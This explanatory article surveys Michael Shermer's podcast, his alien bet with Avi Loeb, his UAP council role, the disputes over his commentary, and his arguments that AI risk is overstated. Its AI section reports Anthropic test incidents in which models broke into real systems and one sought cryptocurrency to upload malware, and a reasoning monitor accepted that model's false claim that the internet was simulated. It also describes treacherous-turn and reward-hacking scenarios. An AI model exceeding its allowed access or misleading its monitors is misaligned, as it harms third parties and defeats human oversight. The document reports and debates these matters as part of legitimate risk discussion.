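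The second reason is a little puzzling, because he was already covering those subjects. Skeptic's list of *Michael Shermer Show* episodes includes numbers 56 to 68, from 2019. By a rough count, seven of those thirteen were mainly about something other than natural science, with guests including the economist Tyler Cowen, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and the philosopher Christian List. The other six dealt with evolution and the behavior of animals and people. For the first episode under the new name, Shermer interviewed Daniel Lieberman, an evolutionary biologist, about exercise.

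So the new name probably described the show better without changing it much. PodRocket's *The Michael Shermer Show* lists among recent guests the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the journalist Ashley Rindsberg, who discussed influencers and distrust of the media. The mixture is similar, but two guests are far too few to show whether the balance has shifted.

Shermer has released episodes more often since the podcast was renamed. He released 99 between January 2019, the month his *Scientific American* column ended, and the renaming two years later, or about 51 a year. He then released another 494 in just under six years, or about 84 a year, reaching episode 644 on November 27, 2026. At that rate, if he read a new book for every episode, he would have to finish one every four or five days.

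A host working at that speed can't check much of what guests say, and this matters most when a guest disputes the mainstream view on a medical question. In July 2024, Shermer had a friendly conversation about COVID with Jay Bhattacharya, a critic of lockdowns who later became director of the National Institutes of Health. The neurologist Jonathan Howard called the episode propaganda in a January 2026 article for Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticizes medical pseudoscience. He accused Shermer of lending credibility to people who went on to damage American science, and added that Shermer had also talked with Robert Malone and Del Bigtree, two prominent critics of vaccines.

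Specialists could answer such people in *Skeptic*'s pro-and-con sections, but a podcast host has to rebut them himself, on the spot, and they usually know the subject better than he does.

### Betting on aliens

In November 2025 Shermer bet the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb $1,000 that nobody would confirm an alien visit to Earth by December 31, 2030. Loeb leads the Galileo Project, which searches for alien technology. Loeb wins if at least two of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society affirm the discovery of alien technology or of an alien life form on Earth. They placed the bet through Long Bets, a program for public predictions.

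Skeptic published arguments from both Shermer and Loeb. Shermer wrote that he had been hearing since 1992 that proof was coming any day. When he asked for it, believers told him it was classified or that someone had threatened them into silence. Loeb argued that the galaxy has billions of Earth-like planets around sun-like stars, most of them billions of years older than the solar system, and that a probe as slow as Voyager could cross the galaxy in less than a billion years. His argument is a good reason to look, but it gives no particular reason to expect a discovery by 2030.

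Shermer said the purpose of the bet was to reveal how confident believers really are. It doesn't do this very well, because the money goes to the Galileo Project Foundation whoever wins. Someone who keeps the winnings should take an even bet only if they think they have more than a 50% chance of winning, but Loeb could sensibly accept this one even if he thought his chances were 1%. The bet's main value is probably that it commits both men in advance to what would count as a discovery.

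The bet also has a precedent in the life of Alfred Russel Wallace, the subject of Shermer's dissertation. In 1870 Wallace accepted a £500 wager from John Hampden, who believed the earth was flat. Wallace set up poles of equal height along six miles of canal and showed through a telescope that they appeared to drop by the amount expected from the earth's curvature. He had to take Hampden to court for the money.

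Shermer does not seem to mind losing. "I hope he wins," he told the physicist Brian Keating in an interview transcribed on Castmagic. In Skeptic's *What Would Falsify Belief in Aliens?*, he wrote that he would change his mind if the evidence changed, but that eyewitness testimony and blurry photographs could not establish the biggest discovery in human history.

Seven months after their bet, Shermer and Loeb became colleagues. Skeptic's *Michael Shermer Named to White House UAP Science Advisory Council* (2026) announced on June 15 that Shermer had joined a new council formed at the request of the White House. UAP stands for unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's term for what most people call UFOs. Loeb leads the council, and two more of its eleven members work on his Galileo Project. Another two co-founded the Sol Foundation, which also studies UAP.

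Shermer described his role as keeping the others grounded. He told his old magazine, Scientific American, in *The White House goes all in on aliens* that nearly everyone else on the council was more open to unusual explanations, including time travelers and beings from other dimensions. "None of that is going to pan out," he said. He can think this and still accept good evidence to the contrary, but it means he will leave most of the search for it to others.

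The council's powers are modest. According to Scientific American, it has no budget beyond some travel expenses and will study archival material such as the videos the Pentagon has released. It reports to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and to a board of officials whose names are secret. It has no access to classified files, so it can't check the claim that has frustrated Shermer for years, that the government is keeping the proof secret.

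### Disputes over his commentary and conduct

Howard's main complaint in January 2026 was about Shermer's comments on transgender people. Senator Josh Hawley had asked whether men can get pregnant, and Shermer suggested answering that biological men cannot, but "biological women who identify as men can get pregnant". He said these people are not actual men, but that he wants to be "tolerant and accepting of everyone however they identify".

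Howard replied in Science-Based Medicine that the question puts transgender people in danger and that Shermer had nothing useful to add. He also quoted Quinnehtukqut McLamore, a psychologist who studies misinformation. McLamore pointed out that Thomas Beatie was legally a man when he became pregnant in 2007, and called Shermer's view of sex and gender an "unfalsifiable personal belief". The journalist Jesse Singal defended Shermer in *How Can Doctors Like This Provide Competent Care To Their Patients?*, noting that Shermer was using the traditional biological definition of a man.

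Both sides agree that some people who live as men, and whom the law may recognize as men, can bear children. They disagree about what the word "man" should mean, which no experiment can settle. McLamore is right that Shermer's definition is unfalsifiable, but so is the legal one, because definitions are not predictions. For the same reason, Shermer cannot conclude from biology alone that these people are not "actual" men.

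Shermer has also criticized the wider movement, telling Reason, a libertarian magazine, that older feminists worry it reduces women to "just body parts". McLamore makes almost the same complaint about Shermer, saying that he reduces womanhood to the capacity for pregnancy.

Evidence matters more in the argument over medical treatment for adolescents. In 2021 Science-Based Medicine retracted the physician Harriet Hall's review of *Irreversible Damage*, Abigail Shrier's book about teenage girls who identify as transgender, and Shermer republished the review in *Skeptic*. Hall then posted a revised version on her own blog. Science-Based Medicine's editors wrote in *The Science of Transgender Treatment* that the revision was clearer about the weakness of one study but kept most of the original errors. The following January, Skeptic (2022) promoted an article by the social psychologist Carol Tavris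 that questioned "affirmative" treatment, which supports the gender a patient identifies with. The introduction condemned the treatment as "the latest dangerous medical practices bubble".

Howard sees all this as part of a pattern in which Shermer attacks people with little power and ignores stronger threats to science. He cites the 2013 column on liberals and science, which the law professor Jonathan Zasloff had criticized at the time for treating a marginal left as equivalent to Republican leaders who denied climate change. He also cites a late-2024 essay titled "Wokeness Poisons Science". It is reasonable to question a skeptic's choice of targets, because a bad choice can mislead readers even if every article is accurate. But Howard relies on a handful of examples, and he would need to count *Skeptic*'s articles and episodes by subject to show that they are typical.

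Shermer has also faced allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies. The science magazine *Undark* reported in 2018 that the allegations had begun to emerge in 2013 and 2014. Illinois Wesleyan University canceled an appearance by Shermer in 2019 after learning of them, and *The Guardian* reported in 2020 that he had lost several speaking engagements because of them.

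## What has he said about the dangers of artificial intelligence?

Shermer has argued since 2012 that people exaggerate the danger of an AI catastrophe, though his reasons have shifted. At first he thought that human-level AI was centuries away. More recently he has argued that machines would have no motive to harm people, and that people would have time to correct them if something went wrong.

### From the singularity to the apocalypse

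In October 2011 Shermer spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York. The singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast that life afterward is unrecognizable, and the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil had set its date at 2045. Shermer mocked the idea in *In the Year 9595*, his January 2012 column for Scientific American. He wrote that he distrusts any prophet who expects the biggest event in history to happen in their own lifetime, and he predicted that the singularity would always be ten years away. He thought AI was "centuries away" from matching human intelligence, because scientists couldn't yet explain how a roundworm thinks, let alone a person.

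His suspicion of prophets is sensible, but his own forecast has held up poorly. It depended on the assumption that engineers have to understand a mind before they can build one. Developers now train large neural networks, which learn abilities that nobody programmed or fully understands. By 2026, according to the AI company Anthropic, some of its Claude models had worked alone on hacking exercises for 10 to 34 hours at a time.

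In 2015 Shermer contributed to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, a collection of short answers by scientists and writers. According to a summary on the website Unearned Wisdom, his answer drew on protopia, Kevin Kelly's idea of small yearly improvements. He expected AI to develop as cars have, which steadily became safer and smarter but never flew.

The comparison leaves out how cars became safer. Manufacturers added seat belts and air bags after many people had died in crashes, and they could do so because each crash left plenty of people alive to learn from it. An existential threat is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, so there may be no chance to improve the design afterward.

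By 2017, Shermer's writing about AI focused mainly on such threats. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Bostrom imagined one whose only goal is to make paperclips. It bears people no ill will, but when it runs out of raw materials, it uses any atoms within reach, including those in human bodies.

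In *Apocalypse A.I.*, his March column, Shermer (2017) raised four objections to AI doomsday scenarios: they need a long series of things to go wrong, AI had developed more slowly than people expected, machines don't share human drives, and a machine would need emotions to want something. He added that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate", so there was plenty of time to build in safeguards. Scientific American's headline for the online version, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, is more guarded.

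The success rate for predictions of human extinction has to be zero, because if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Anyone who checks the record will find no successes, whether the danger was one in a million or one in two, just as any living person will find that predictions of their death have always been wrong.

The record of past forecasts is more informative about smaller disasters. Survivors could have confirmed a forecast of worldwide famine, and the failure of many such forecasts is a fair reason to distrust people who make them confidently. But the warnings about superintelligence described what would happen if somebody built it, and nobody had, so they could not yet have been proved wrong.

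### The argument in Skeptic

The same year, Shermer gave the subject a special section in his magazine, Skeptic. The *Artificial Superintelligence* issue had three articles on it, by Shermer, Peter Kassan and Matthew Graves. Shermer's is listed on the contents page as "Is Artificial Intelligence an Existential Threat?" and in Pocketmags' edition as *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*. He began with a list of earlier alarms, from nuclear war and overpopulation to Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump. The list shows that people use the word "existential" loosely, though nuclear war, at least, is still dangerous.

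He has also tried to explain why intelligent people believe in AI doom. Lifeboat Foundation's *Why Pessimistic Predictions For Future of AI May be More Hype* reports that he explains it the same way he explains other weird beliefs, by saying that clever people are good at rationalizing. This might explain why someone holds a false belief, but it can't show that the belief is false, and it applies just as well to clever people who dismiss the danger.

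Graves made the case for concern in Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*. He knew the arguments well but was hardly neutral, since he worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded. Graves wrote that a superintelligent machine would probably lack empathy and fairness as well as aggression. It would pursue whatever goal its designers gave it. Since money, energy and computers help with almost any ambitious goal, it could end up competing with people for them.

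Even a modest goal might lead to this. Graves imagined telling a machine to put a single strawberry on a plate and stop. If the machine's only goal is to maximize the probability that it has succeeded, it can always raise that probability a little, for instance by seizing the world's computers to simulate ways it might be wrong.

Shermer's article also drew a rebuttal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Émile Torres (2017) compared humanity to an ant colony on a building site, where the builders don't hate the ants but are more powerful and want something else. Torres thought Shermer had not seriously engaged with the research, in which scholars warn against imagining AI as human and see its difference from humans as a reason to worry. Torres allowed that superintelligence might be an over-hyped risk,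 but said nobody could yet rule it out as confidently as Shermer did in his title.

Shermer does not seem to have answered Torres by name. Seven years later he repeated, almost word for word, several of the passages Torres had criticized.

### Protopia and the pause

By then, ChatGPT had made AI risk a public issue. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under current conditions, the likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". An open letter that eventually had more than 33,000 signatures asked AI companies to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. Shermer discussed both with the science fiction writer David Brin that April, in Skeptic's *AI SciFi*. He has since interviewed Bostrom, in Skeptic's *An AI... Utopia?*, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in The Michael Shermer Show's *The Road to Singularity*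 (2024).

In *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, published in Skeptic in July 2024, Shermer rejected both utopian and doomsday views of AI. As a former evangelist, he found Kurzweil's promises of immortality and limitless prosperity too much like religion.

Shermer softens his position somewhat in the essay. He recommends a document from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that describes four risks: people using AI to do harm, companies and countries racing one another, accidents at the organizations that develop it, and "rogue" AIs that escape human control. He now says AI is "very likely" not an existential threat, a weaker claim than the title of his 2017 article. He also no longer claims that AI is developing slowly, only that its pace has left time for ethical deliberation.

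But he rejects a pause. Its supporters often appeal to the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who say a possible catastrophe won't happen. Shermer replies that nobody can prove that something will never cause harm, that warnings of catastrophe cause needless anxiety, and that a pause would delay life-saving drugs and treatments.

The delay is his best argument, since it is a real cost. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that a six-month pause costs 500,000. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

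500,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1/16,000.

A short pause might not achieve even that. But this is the same kind of reasoning as in Shermer's own argument about the rustle in the grass, where a small chance of a predator justifies running away. To reject the pause, he needs to show that the risk is tiny or that a pause would not reduce it. He gives seven reasons for doubting the risk.

### Motives and morals

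Shermer argues that natural selection gave people fear and anger because a brain small enough to pass through the birth canal can't calculate every danger in time. Machines don't have this limit, he says, so nobody would need to give them emotions. He then borrows from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, whose own answer to the Edge question, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), accused doomsayers of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker thought a machine could be very good at solving problems without any desire to dominate.

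Shermer adopts the science writer Michael Chorost's argument that an AI can't want anything until it has feelings, and that once it has them, it will have to learn right from wrong to get along in a world that people run. Shermer adds that it might become cooperative and even altruistic. Here he relies on the philosopher Peter Singer's "escalator of reason", the idea that reasoning about morality leads people to extend their concern to others.

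Torres answered that a heat-seeking missile has no feelings and still hits its target. A machine can pursue a goal, and harm anyone in its way, without wanting the goal as a person does. Graves answered the point about getting along by arguing that people bargain with others of roughly equal power, but a machine far more capable than people might do better by force.

In September 2026, Anthropic published relevant evidence in an assessment of four incidents from its security testing. Its models were supposed to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into real organizations' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, was trying to upload malicious software to a public library of computer code. It needed an email account to do that and a phone number to open the account,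 so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise. That fits Pinker's view that ability doesn't bring a lust for power. But it also fits Graves's view that a machine doesn't need one, since Mythos 5 tried to get money simply because it was useful.

The evidence supports Chorost's view less well. Anthropic mentions that another model, Claude Fable 5, made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after describing price-fixing as unethical. Evidently a model can state a moral rule without following it, as people can.

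These incidents show that a machine can do harm while pursuing an ordinary task, without any of the human drives that Shermer considers necessary. They don't show that an AI would exterminate anyone. The models had instructions to hack something, and the usual safeguards were off.

### Time to correct mistakes

Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Shermer answers that technology advances in small steps, so there will be warning signs and people will have time to intervene. In his 2017 column he quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether people wouldn't notice and switch the computers off.

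Torres objected that AI, unlike cars, can help design better versions of itself, so each improvement may speed up the next. Torres calculated that a simulated brain running a million times faster than a human one could earn a PhD in under five minutes. That is probably too fast for most subjects, since experiments take time no matter how fast the brain runs. But if progress accelerates, people can't tell much from its past pace about how much warning they will get.

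Anthropic didn't notice one of the four incidents, which happened in January 2026, until August. Its pre-release tests had not predicted misbehavior this serious. Mythos 5 kept stating that the internet it could reach was a simulation, and when Anthropic later tested a new system for monitoring the models' reasoning, the monitor also accepted the claim.

On the other hand, Anthropic did find the problem, and its newer models do better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. Shermer expects this sort of gradual correction, although 30% is still a lot, and the models may behave differently outside a simulation.

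Shermer expects that there will be enough time without a pause. Anthropic doesn't take this for granted, and it supports pacing the development of the most advanced AI, partly to give safety and security research time to keep up with the models' abilities. It has also agreed to let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigate the four incidents independently.

### Contradictions and long chains

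Shermer takes another argument from Pinker, who considers the doomsday stories self-refuting. In Pinker's view, they require people to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require the AI to be a genius, yet too stupid to understand what people meant.

The second half leaves out the main worry, that an AI might understand perfectly well and still do something else. Graves gave the example of a machine whose trainer rewards it by pressing a button. The trainer hopes it will learn to be helpful, but it may only learn to get the button pressed. Cooperating is the best way to do that while the machine is weak, but once it is strong enough, it can take the button. As for the first half, Anthropic did test its models, and the break-ins happened during those tests.

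Shermer's last argument comes from Alan Winfield, an engineering professor who works on robot ethics. Winfield listed five things that must all happen: people build an AI equal to a human, the AI comes to understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts consuming resources, and people fail to shut it down. He concluded that the risk was "not impossible" but improbable.

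Whether it is improbable depends on how likely each step is. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. For example, human engineers could build a superintelligence without an earlier AI that understood its own workings.

Graves replied to this argument in the same issue of *Skeptic*. He agreed that a chain fails if any link does, but pointed out that there can be several ways to reach the same result. If there are three independent ways to build a human-level AI, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. That makes the first step likelier than it looks, but Graves's argument also required the machine to have the wrong goals and people to be unable to stop it, and the calculation does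 not show that either is likely.

### Wright and Pinker on the podcast

In August 2026 Shermer interviewed the journalist Robert Wright about his book *The God Test*. Wright expects AI to disrupt economies, politics and family life all at once, and told Fortune (2026) that "it is going to be an earthquake". According to the description of the episode, Skeptic's *Are We Building a God?*, Wright argued that deep learning resembles evolution, because neural networks find solutions on their own and sometimes recreate abilities that natural selection built into the brain. If he is right, Shermer's roundworm is not much of an obstacle, since evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding.

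Shermer pressed Wright on whether an AI understands what it says, why a superintelligence would seek power, and whether extinction is a realistic possibility or "science-fiction doomerism". He had raised the same doubts in his 2024 essay. His questions don't show whether Wright's answers changed his mind.

His guest on November 27 was Pinker. In that episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) asked, among other things, where precise-sounding estimates of the odds of extinction come from. It is a good question, because nobody has a record of past superintelligences to base them on. But Shermer's "very likely not" is also an estimate. If he means he is 95% confident, he is still allowing a one-in-twenty chance that AI threatens humanity's survival.

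Four days earlier, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) had attacked "AI 2027", a scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote with several forecasters. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He had challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined because he considers competitive debates a poor way to find the truth.

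In 2017 Shermer had published Graves's argument alongside his own. Pinker was less likely to challenge Shermer, since two of the seven reasons in Shermer's essay came from Pinker.
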